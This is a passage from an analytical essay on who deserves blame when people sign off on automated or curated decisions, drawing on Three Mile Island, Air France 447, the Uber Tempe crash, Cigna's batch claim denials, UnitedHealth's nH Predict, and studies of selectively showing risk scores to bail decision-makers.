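In the Kemeny report, the President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but said this did not "speak to the fundamental causes." It found that the operators' training had not covered serious accidents well enough, and that the relevant procedures were confusing enough to lead a reader to do what the operators did.

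Its most damaging evidence concerned an incident in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. There too, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no serious harm followed. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in a memo that the same mistake in other circumstances could cause a very serious accident, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. The company sent no new instructions. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility had raised similar concerns, also without result.

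People closer to the control room had also given warnings. Burns and Roe recognised the danger of too many alarms while designing the plant but never resolved it. After an incident in April 1978, a Three Mile Island operator complained to his superiors about the control room, but the utility did nothing to fix the problems.

The President's Commission attributed these shortcomings to the utility, its suppliers and the regulator. Other investigators mostly agreed. GAO, Congress's audit agency, reviewed eight investigative reports in *Three Mile Island* (1980). It found that most blamed a combination of equipment faults, training, design and procedures, and that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time.

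The newspapers and the Kemeny report agreed on what the operators did but differed over how much it explained the accident. Elish thinks the report leaned towards blaming people, since an early passage says that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor. But that phrase can also cover failures by engineers, managers and regulators, all of whom the report's findings criticise.

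Judged by the knowledge condition, the designers are more to blame than the operators. Babcock & Wilcox had a written description of the mistake and its possible consequences, while the operators were misled by an indicator light and by their training. The operators still deserve some criticism for dismissing the pipe temperature and missing an uncovered light, but much less than the early headlines suggested.

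### Misplaced blame and protected machines

Elish's term grew out of research on aircraft. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) traced the history of autopilot and cruise control, including lawsuits over autopilots, and found that the focus on human responsibility persisted as automation took over more of the work. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and Elish notes that courts have consistently upheld this, no matter how much of the flying software does.

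A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which "protects the integrity of the technological system." The term implies both that people blame someone who had little control over what the system did, and that this misplaced blame benefits the technology and those behind it, because the operator appears to be at fault and the machine keeps its reputation. Elish says this can happen by accident or by intention, so a company need not have planned it.

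Each claim can be true without the other. A company might unfairly blame an operator and still have to pay for the accident and redesign its product. Or an operator might deserve the blame, and the company might still escape scrutiny because attention is on the operator.

There is a good case that blame for the Three Mile Island accident was misdirected at the operators, at least in the first months of press coverage. The case that blaming them protected the nuclear industry is weaker, and any protection was brief. Public distrust of nuclear power increased, and the NRC lists tougher equipment requirements, better instruments and closer inspections among the accident's consequences.

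Elish describes a mechanism that would make the protection more durable. Regulators certify an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a badly designed handover then causes an accident, the certificate has no category for that failure, so the pilot is treated as the only part of the system that malfunctioned. The same could happen with a summariser that a vendor tests only for the accuracy of the sentences it includes. A summary that omits the decisive letter would pass the test, and the signer would appear to have made the only mistake.

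### Air France 447: the blame moves to the companies

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two relatively young pilots in control. One pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but these two did not manage it, and all 228 people on board died.

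The information reaching the pilots made recovery harder. According to Elish, the aircraft's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action seemed to trigger the alarm. French investigators listed system feedback and training among the causes, along with the crew's responses, but American news outlets led with the pilots' role.

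In France, investigating judges dismissed the criminal case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, but an appeal court sent both companies to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted them in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the court found that the companies had made some errors but saw no indisputable causal link with the crash. Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

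Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) criticises Airbus's choice of what to show on the cockpit display that reports system failures, a fault similar to one in a curation policy. The court held that, after the first incidents in which all three airspeed sensors failed, Airbus should have added a general message explaining the origin of the failure. Such a message, shown within the first seconds, would have helped the crew react properly. The court also faulted Airbus for underrating the danger of these failures and telling airlines too little about them. It found that Air France had trained its crews inadequately and made poor use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each of these faults contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

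Airbus announced the same day that it would take the case to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus pointed out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the position that prosecutors took at the first trial.

The conviction is a counterexample to any simple version of the protection claim, though it took almost 17 years and the fines are tiny for companies of this size. It doesn't settle how much moral blame the pilots deserve, because they were dead and the court was trying only the two companies. Elish herself accepts that the pilots had enough information to react, but argues that the system had left them poorly placed to use it. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible." As a moral verdict, that may put too little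 blame on the pilots.

### The Uber crash in Tempe: a driver who was not watching

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days the local police chief told a newspaper that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

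Two months later, a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal crash investigator, described serious problems with the car. Elish recounts that the software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own safety features whenever the car drove itself. With those features on, the car would probably have stopped in time.

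But police also said that Vasquez had been streaming a television show before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause, Motor Authority reports. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

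If the police were right, Vasquez shares the blame, because she knew what her job was, chose not to do it, and could have braked. But decades of research had found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention and then taking over at the last moment. Google had changed direction on self-driving cars because it could not solve this problem. According to MIT Technology Review, Elish thinks regulators should consider whether the role given to safety drivers is reasonable.

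The case therefore fits the protection claim better than the claim about misdirected blame. Vasquez deserved some blame, and she was the only one criminally charged, although Uber had made the decisions about braking. But the outcome alone doesn't prove that her guilt protected the company. Prosecutors might have declined to charge Uber even if she had been watching the road, because proving that a company is criminally liable is different from showing that its car was badly designed.

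### When a signer is a crumple zone

Elish gives the Therac-25 as an example of an automated system without a moral crumple zone. This computerised radiation machine was involved in six known overdose accidents in the 1980s. A software error made it indicate that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. Press reports blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was because the story became public only after months of inquiry, and because the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients' complaints of pain. Operators seem to attract the blame only when they have some visible control. A signer always has visible control, because the signature is on record even if there is no record of the missing fact.

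Her article concerns public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. It relies on a few famous accidents and selected headlines, which can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. Experiments on blame are better suited to that question. The label also implies that blame is misdirected, which we can't judge without first knowing how much blame the operator deserved.

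It must first be established that the caseworker who cut a disability payment was actually blamed, perhaps through a disciplinary hearing or a newspaper story, and then that the blame exceeded what the caseworker's knowledge and control could justify. The second point depends on whether anything in this summary gave a reason to open the file, whether the quota left time to do so, and whether refusing to sign would have changed the result.

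Investigators can help judge whether one person is to blame by checking what others did in the same position. The Davis-Besse crew had made much the same mistake as the crew at Three Mile Island, which suggests that the problem lay in what both had learned and could see. Similarly, an investigator could give the caseworker's summary to 20 colleagues with the same ten minutes. If nearly all of them approved the cut, that would be evidence against singling out one person. It would not be conclusive, because a whole office can become careless, so the investigator should also give another 20 the full file and enough time to read it. If most of them kept the payment, the summary and the quota would be the more likely causes of the mistake.

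The investigator would also have to find out what the agency and the software company knew. The equivalent of the Babcock & Wilcox memo might be an internal test showing that the summariser drops specialists' letters, or a caseworker's unanswered complaint. Evidence that the agency closed its inquiry after disciplining the caseworker, without changing the summariser or the quota, would help show that blaming the caseworker protected the agency and the company.

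Even if the caseworker had known that letters were missing and deserved the blame, the agency could still be using that caseworker to avoid questions about why it expected caseworkers to handle 45 files a day.

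## Insurance doctors who sign sorted claims: when ignorance excuses

The caseworker with 45 files a day had about ten minutes for each. Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied more than 300,000 payment claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The Cigna figures come from internal documents that the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on in 2023.

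Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a claim go through this process. His doctor suspected that his bone pain came from a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, calling the test not "medically necessary" in a letter signed by a medical director, a doctor it employs to review claims. That director denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Cigna both designed and deployed the sorting process.

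### How Cigna sorted the claims

Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician turned executive, listed tests and treatments and the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each. Software compares the codes on each claim with the list. Cigna automatically pays the claims that match, and a medical director rejects the rest in batches with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Muney said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

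Before PxDx, a nurse and then a doctor looked at a claim before Cigna denied it. Their review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay small bills. Batch signing removed that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that the change would lead Cigna to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, save about $2.4 million, and "create a negative customer experience." Cigna added the test. It expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

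Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. That would have taken about 40 hours at the average of 1.2 seconds a claim, but more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work, at two minutes a claim. Nobody who set or saw those numbers could have believed that the doctors were reading files.

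Cigna disputes much of this account. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that a physician whose claim fails can resubmit it with another code. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care, that most patients who use in-network providers owe nothing extra, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna says that a physician individually reviews mismatched claims, no more than 50 at a time.

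Most of these points are compatible with what ProPublica reported. The 94% figure measures how often the codes matched, not how often Cigna was right to deny the rest. The main conflict is over "individual review," and it is hard to see what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

In court, Cigna (2025) has also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm," and it says elsewhere that the process involves no artificial intelligence. This matters little for blame, because a list of codes is a written curation policy, and it withheld everything but the codes from the person who signed. If anything, a written list makes ignorance harder to excuse than a learned ranking, because a medical director could have read it.

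Van Terheyden's case also shows that opening the file might not have been enough to get the claim approved. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor reviewed the case and upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test is how a deficiency is found. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid. The first doctor's speed is good evidence that nobody reviewed the claim, but weaker evidence that a review would have changed the decision.

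A proposed class action against Cigna, filed in California in 2023, is still at the evidence-gathering stage. In 2025 the judge ruled that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, names two remaining plaintiffs and proposes that arguments over class status run until March 2027.

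### nH Predict, and staff who could see the patient

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict raises a different problem, because some of the staff involved dealt with patients directly. The tool predicts how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million others in a database. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Wendell Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, writes that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

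Potter cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, an employee could know a patient needed another week and still have good reason to go along with the prediction. Unlike PxDx, which mainly undermines the knowledge condition, a target like this undermines the control condition.

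The complaint is best known for alleging a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. UnitedHealth says the tool makes no coverage decisions. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services arm, described it as a guide to inform families and providers about the care a patient may need, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

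No court has yet decided who is right. The surviving claims are for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's coverage documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and on how it evaluated and disciplined the staff who recommended care. It does not require the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suggestive, but it doesn't show which of the extra denials were wrong. At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint and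 gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### What a rule requiring a doctor achieves

Cigna needed the signatures because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. California already required a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation when ProPublica published its story. Maryland's insurance regulator said medical directors who merely rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with that state's law.

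California has since gone further. Under SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool," so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI.

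The law lists what the signer must consider, so approval without review clearly breaches it. But it sets no minimum time per claim and no maximum number of claims per doctor. An insurer could give its doctors the whole file and only 30 seconds to read it. Their signatures would look better than the ones Cigna collected, but would be about as weak as evidence that a doctor had considered the claim.

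### Does not knowing excuse the doctor?

Anna, a hypothetical medical director, signs a batch of 50 denials that includes a claim like van Terheyden's. She doesn't know that the patient had bone pain or that the test found a deficiency, so she doesn't realize that she is doing him an injustice.

That excuses her unless her ignorance is culpable, meaning that she is to blame for it. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. He didn't know of the danger, but he would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. On the usual account, he is to blame for the injury because he is to blame for not reading the journal. Philosophers call this tracing, since it traces blame for an ignorant act back to an earlier failure. In Anna's case, the most obvious earlier failure is agreeing to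 sign files she hadn't read.

Michael Zimmerman, in 1997, and Gideon Rosen, in 2003, argued that tracing excuses far more people than we tend to think. Their arguments differ in detail but share these steps:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
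3. If they were also ignorant that the earlier act was wrong, the same test applies to that ignorance, and so on back.
4. Therefore the chain has to end with something they did while knowing that it was wrong.

Zimmerman concluded that knowingly doing wrong is uncommon enough that many ignorant wrongdoers escape blame. Rosen instead concluded that we should rarely be confident that someone is blameworthy, because we can rarely tell whether they acted against their own better judgement.

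Suppose Anna's colleagues all sign batches, her manager tells her the lawyers have approved it, and she thinks a denial just corrects a coding mistake. She never decides to do anything she believes is wrong, so on this view she is excused. Some of this resembles what happened at Cigna, where a former executive said the team had worried about a "legal gray zone" and the legal department had told them the idea was OK. But two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients. If they thought so while they were signing, even Rosen and Zimmerman could blame them. It is an uncomfortable result that, on this view, doctors who had qualms are blameworthy while any who never thought about the matter are excused.

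It is also hard to identify the earlier moment to which responsibility should be traced. One Cigna medical director had worked there for over 30 years, much longer than PxDx had existed, so taking the job can't have meant agreeing to sign unread claims. Signing the first batch is a better candidate. After that, each monthly scorecard was a reminder of how many claims the doctor had signed and how little time they had taken.

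Other philosophers deny that blame for ignorance must trace back to a knowing wrong. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people are to blame for ignorance they could reasonably have been expected to avoid but didn't, because of vices such as laziness, overconfidence or dismissiveness. George Sher, in *Who Knew?* (2009), argued that a person can be responsible for a lapse they were never aware of if it falls below the standard that applies to them and stems from their own character and attitudes. On either view, a doctor who signs thousands of medical denials may be blameworthy because she never wondered whether they were sound.

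This reply is more convincing in Anna's case, though only for part of what she didn't know. She could not have known that this particular denial was wrong. But any doctor should know that symptoms and history can justify a test that the billing code doesn't, and that some patients in 60,000 unread claims will have had good reasons for their tests. Unlike the caseworker, who read a summary that looked complete, Anna knows she has read nothing. She is knowingly taking a risk with other people's money, which is closer to recklessness than to ignorance.

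Anna can also be criticized without any appeal to tracing. She signs a statement that a test was not medically necessary, and the patient will assume that a doctor considered the question. She knows that no doctor did. Signing is misleading even if the denial is correct, and even if Cigna would have found someone else to sign.

### A minister and an incomplete brief

Courts have dealt with a similar problem in government, where ministers sign decisions based on summaries that officials prepare. The leading Australian case is *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A commissioner had recommended granting land in the Northern Territory to its traditional Aboriginal owners and had commented on the harm this might do to others, including a mining company, Peko-Wallsend. The company had not told him exactly where its valuable uranium deposit lay, so his report badly understated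 what it stood to lose. The company later wrote to the government to correct this. A new minister then took over, and he approved the grant after his department gave him a brief that left out the correction.

The High Court of Australia held that the decision was invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister can't read every paper and may rely on a summary, even one that leaves out insignificant facts. But if a minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a material fact he is bound to consider, he has failed to consider that fact. Justice Mason wrote of material of which a minister has "actual or constructive knowledge," the latter being knowledge that the law attributes to someone whether or not they have it. The law treated the minister as knowing what was in the department's files, so he could not defend the decision by saying that nobody had told him.

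That is no harsher than the should-have-known view, even though the minister had no reason to suspect an omission, because the court was deciding whether the grant could stand, not whether the minister was a bad person or should pay for anything. It set the grant aside so that he could decide again with the facts in front of him. A new decision is often worth more to the person affected than blame. Van Terheyden wanted Cigna to look at his blood test, and it took him two rounds of appeal to get that.

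The case binds Australian officials exercising statutory powers, and an American insurer is in a very different legal position. But its reasoning suits decisions based on curated information well. An organisation that holds the decisive fact should not be able to rely on the ignorance of the employee it kept the fact from. If the same rule applied to the benefits office, the agency would be treated as knowing about the specialist's letter because it was in the file, and the benefit cut would be invalid without proof that the caseworker was careless.

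### Can a careful signer spot a bad filter?

So far the signers have had little chance to do better. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested people who had the evidence in front of them and unlimited time. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of what the participants believed was an AI system. The researchers had written its answers themselves. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra clue that something was badly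 wrong.

The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the system would have done alone. Later they caught some of the system's mistakes and did better than it, but they did worse than participants did before seeing its advice. Only 12.5% mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes.

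Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the system's, a common proposal for keeping people alert. In the last block, when the system was always wrong, this group scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate over the session, but they changed some correct ones to match the system. Their confidence in their own judgement had dropped sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves first.

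The experiment was small, and heart sounds are hard to judge. The participants had no patient to examine and no other records, and a system that collapses within 40 cases is unusual. The mismatched pictures appeared only in the last block, so we can't tell how much of that block's result came from the pictures and how much from the wrong advice. Still, the finding fits older research. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on 33% to 48% of mammograms.

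Anna would probably catch some errors more easily than these participants did, since a blood test that confirms a deficiency is plainer evidence than a faint murmur. But she has the same difficulty judging the filter itself, because she rarely learns which of her denials were wrong. If Cigna's estimate was right, 95% of patients never appeal. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may have to share accountability, because they can monitor thousands of cases for patterns that no single physician could see. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them, a test that a deployer could run immediately. Cigna could have slipped ten plainly valid claims into a batch of 50. If a doctor signed all 50 denials in ten seconds, both the doctor and Cigna's review process would have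 failed the test.

### What Anna can fairly be blamed for

Anna is not to blame for missing the error in one patient's claim, because she had only the codes, 1.2 seconds and no warning, but she is to blame for signing off on a review that never took place and for not objecting to it. Cigna is more to blame than she is, because it wrote the list, set the workload and counted the signatures. Disciplining her while keeping the process would make her a moral crumple zone. Experiments on malpractice could test whether jurors would agree.

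A medical director who can open the files but has no time to read them all can still read some. Suppose that one denial in 20 is wrong. Twenty denials picked at random would then include at least one mistake 64% of the time, and 60 would do so 95% of the time. At two minutes each, 60 files take two hours. If she recognises a mistake when she reads one, she can find out this way whether the filter is safe to rely on, though not whether every patient's denial was right. If she has access to the files and doesn't spend two hours on this in a year, she has little excuse for not knowing whether the filter is safe.

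If a doctor has enough time to read every file but leaves one unopened, she is careless and to blame for the wrong denials that result. If she reads the file attentively and the software's advice still misleads her, as it did the participants in the heart-sound experiment, she deserves little blame or none. She made the effort her job required, and whoever deployed the software was better placed to notice that it was failing.

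A warning changes what the doctor is to blame for only if it is more specific than the note on every VA summary sheet. If outside reviewers have overturned three of her vitamin D denials this month, she has a reason to open the file on the fourth before signing. If she signs it unread, she is to blame for the denial itself as well as for her careless routine.

Fear of punishment can reduce that blame. An employee who sees that a patient needs another week of care but will be disciplined for exceeding a 1% target has less freedom than Anna. But the employee can usually put her disagreement in writing, and then the manager who set the target can't claim ignorance.

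## Bail predictions: a policy that chooses when to show the risk score

Cigna's process gave its doctors the same limited information about every claim. Other curation policies vary what signers see from case to case, based on a prediction of how they will use it. Researchers have tested one such policy on a task modelled on bail, in which an American judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many of these judges receive a risk score, an algorithm's estimate of how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges usually see the score every time, but a selective policy shows it only when the judge is likely to decide better with it.

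To build such a policy, the designer needs a reliance model, which predicts how a person will decide with and without a given piece of information. The designer also has to define "better", which means deciding how bad it is to detain someone who would have behaved well, compared with releasing someone who goes on to offend.

### How the policy works

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, gave an early demonstration. They began with data from an experiment in which people predicted a defendant's risk, saw the algorithm's score and could then revise their prediction. In 36% of cases the person had been closer to the truth than the algorithm, and in about a third of those, seeing the score made the person's prediction worse. Noti and Chen wanted a system that would hold the score back in such cases. It works as follows:

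1. The person reads a short description of a defendant, covering age, gender, race, the alleged offence and any earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. They then predict the chance of a violation, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.
2. The algorithm calculates its own score from the same description, minus race and gender. The person doesn't see this score yet.
3. The advising policy takes the description, the score and the person's prediction, and estimates whether the score is likely to be closer to the truth.
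4. If so, the score appears and the person may revise their prediction. Otherwise the first prediction stands, and the person moves on without learning what the score was.

The researchers built the algorithm from the records of 47,141 defendants whom American courts had released before trial, so they knew whether each had broken the terms of release. They trained the advising policy separately, on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made without help. They labelled a prediction "advise" if the algorithm's prediction was closer than the person's to what the defendant did, and "do not advise" otherwise. A third of the predictions received the label "advise".

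This policy only partly models reliance. It has the person's unaided prediction, because the person has just entered it, but it doesn't estimate what they will do after seeing the score. It is based on the assumption that a more accurate score will help. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, estimate the probability that a particular person will accept advice that contradicts them, using that person's confidence and past responses. Their method gives advice only when acceptance is likely and the expected gain is worth the effort of reconsidering. They tested it on simulated people. In a courtroom it could save judges time, but it would rarely contradict a judge who never listens to advice, even though that judge may need contradicting the most.

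### Better predictions, different mistakes

Noti and Chen recruited 1,096 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each made predictions about 50 defendants, for a total of 54,800 predictions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five conditions, which differed in when the score appeared. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the squared error, so a participant who predicts a 40% risk for a defendant who goes on to violate is off by 0.6 and scores 0.64.

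| When the score appeared | Accuracy | Compliant defendants rated high-risk | Violators rated low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 53% | 36% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 | 39% | 44% |
| Every time | 0.770 | 38% | 42% |
| When the learned policy chose | 0.781 | 23% | 51% |
| Whenever it really was closer to the truth | 0.825 | 20% | 38% |

The learned policy beat showing the score every time, even though it showed the score in only 37% of cases. The algorithm on its own did slightly better on this measure, at about 0.80, and slightly worse on a second measure that doesn't square the error. Nobody could use the policy in the last row, because it depends on knowing the outcome in advance, but its result shows how much predictions could improve with better choices about when to show the score.

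In 74% of cases, the learned policy made the right choice about whether to show the score. When it did show the score, participants read that "your current prediction is likely to have high error" and that they should improve it by changing it to the algorithm's figure. In about a third of these cases, their own prediction had been at least as accurate as the algorithm's. They still adopted its exact figure 74% of the time when it differed from theirs, compared with 31% for participants who saw the score every time.

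Noti and Chen found a "scarcity effect", meaning that people respond more strongly to advice they see less often. In the group that saw scores at random, people who saw fewer scores followed them more, though the correlation between how many they saw and how often they adopted the exact figure was modest (−0.23). Noti and Chen say their design can't isolate what caused the much larger gap between 74% and 31%. The wording of the message may have contributed, although the random group read a neutral message and still adopted the score 68% of the time. If the scarcity effect is real, a deployer who shows advice less often also makes that advice harder for the signer to resist.

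To count the two kinds of mistake, the researchers converted percentages into "high-risk" and "low-risk". They set the threshold afterwards, at 30%, because this gave the best F-score, a standard measure that balances finding violators against raising false alarms. A defendant whom a participant rated at 40% counted as high-risk, and one rated at 30% as low-risk. Participants didn't choose this threshold, and they weren't deciding whether to detain anyone.

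The percentages in the last two columns refer to groups of different sizes, since most defendants comply. In Noti and Chen's dataset, 32.6% of defendants were violators. If the average error rates held for 1,000 such defendants, people without advice would wrongly rate about 355 as high-risk and 118 as low-risk. With the learned policy, they would wrongly rate about 154 as high-risk and 168 as low-risk. The policy would therefore produce about 200 fewer false alarms but miss about 50 more violators. If missing a violator is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, giving people no advice is better than using the learned policy.

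In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of such a threshold "a normative rather than an empirical matter." The choice of labels Noti and Chen used to train their policy was also normative. A label of "advise" meant only that the algorithm was closer to the outcome, so underrating a dangerous defendant counted no more than overrating a harmless one. Most defendants were harmless, and unaided participants rated more than half of those as high-risk. Much of the possible improvement therefore lay in lowering ratings, which probably explains why the policy reduced overrating but increased underrating.

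False alarms fell for both black and white defendants, but the gap between the groups remained. Participants using the learned policy wrongly rated 32% of compliant black defendants and 13% of compliant white defendants as high-risk. Among participants who saw every score, the figures were 46% and 30%.

The experiment also supports selective advice for a reason other than accuracy. The algorithm never gave a risk of zero, but people without advice did in 10.5% of their predictions, and those predictions were more accurate than their others. People who saw every score almost never gave zeros, while those using the learned policy gave them as often as people without advice. Selective advice apparently preserved more of people's own judgement, which matters for attributability because that depends on whose judgement a decision expresses.

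The participants were lay people who had a few facts about each defendant and a bonus for accuracy. A judge sees the defendant in person, hears lawyers argue and must weigh more than risk. The records also leave out everyone a judge had detained, so the results may not hold for the defendants who seemed most dangerous.

### Putting a value on information

In September 2026, Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, treated the decision to show something as a calculation of its value of information, the expected fall in a person's error or loss when they see it:

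VoI(x) = r0(x) − r1(x)

Here x stands for the recorded features of a case, r0 is the expected loss when people decide such cases without the information, and r1 is the expected loss when they have it. If people misjudge 30% of a certain kind of case without the information and 20% with it, the value is 0.10. If the information misleads them more often than it corrects them, the value is negative.

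Showing information can take money or attention, so the designer may have a budget that allows it in only a share B of cases. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy then uses a threshold. It ranks cases by their value of information and shows the information in the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out or the value falls to zero. Suppose the budget covers 30% of cases. If the information would help in 50% of cases, the policy shows it in the top 30% and withholds it in the other 20% where it would help. If it would help in only 10%, the policy shows it in those cases and leaves the rest of the budget unused.

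Nobody can watch the same person decide the same case for the first time both with and without the information. Designers have to compare different people instead, and this requires several assumptions:

- Apart from the recorded features, nothing that affects how well people decide a case also affected whether they saw the information.
- Every kind of case appears in the data both with and without it.
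- The people who decided with it come from the same population as those who decided without it.
- Seeing the information in one case does not change how someone decides another.

The last assumption looks doubtful for risk scores. Noti and Chen's participants changed their unaided predictions after seeing the algorithm's scores in earlier cases. And if people follow advice more when they see it less often, r1 depends on how often the policy shows the score, so changing the policy also changes the numbers it is based on.

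The formula also averages over decision-makers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Angelova and colleagues on 62 judges. A minority of these judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, perhaps because they were better at picking out relevant facts it lacked. A policy fitted to the average judge could make such a judge's decisions worse by showing them the score.

Giacchetta and colleagues tested their policy in two user studies. In one, 272 participants sorted emails into fraudulent and legitimate, and in the other, 273 identified objects in distorted photographs. In each study, some participants chose when to ask for an AI model's answer, and the policy chose for the others. Participants could get help on at most 6 or 14 of the 20 items. With photographs, participants were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose themselves. With emails, the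 figures were 82% and 83%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The email result may reflect how people treat advice they didn't request. On emails the policy would have selected, participants who had asked for advice followed it 96% of the time, compared with 85% for those who received it automatically. If those who received it automatically had always followed it, their accuracy would have been 85%. A tighter budget did not significantly change how often people followed the advice in either study. This is some evidence against a strong scarcity effect, although the studies were not designed to test for one.

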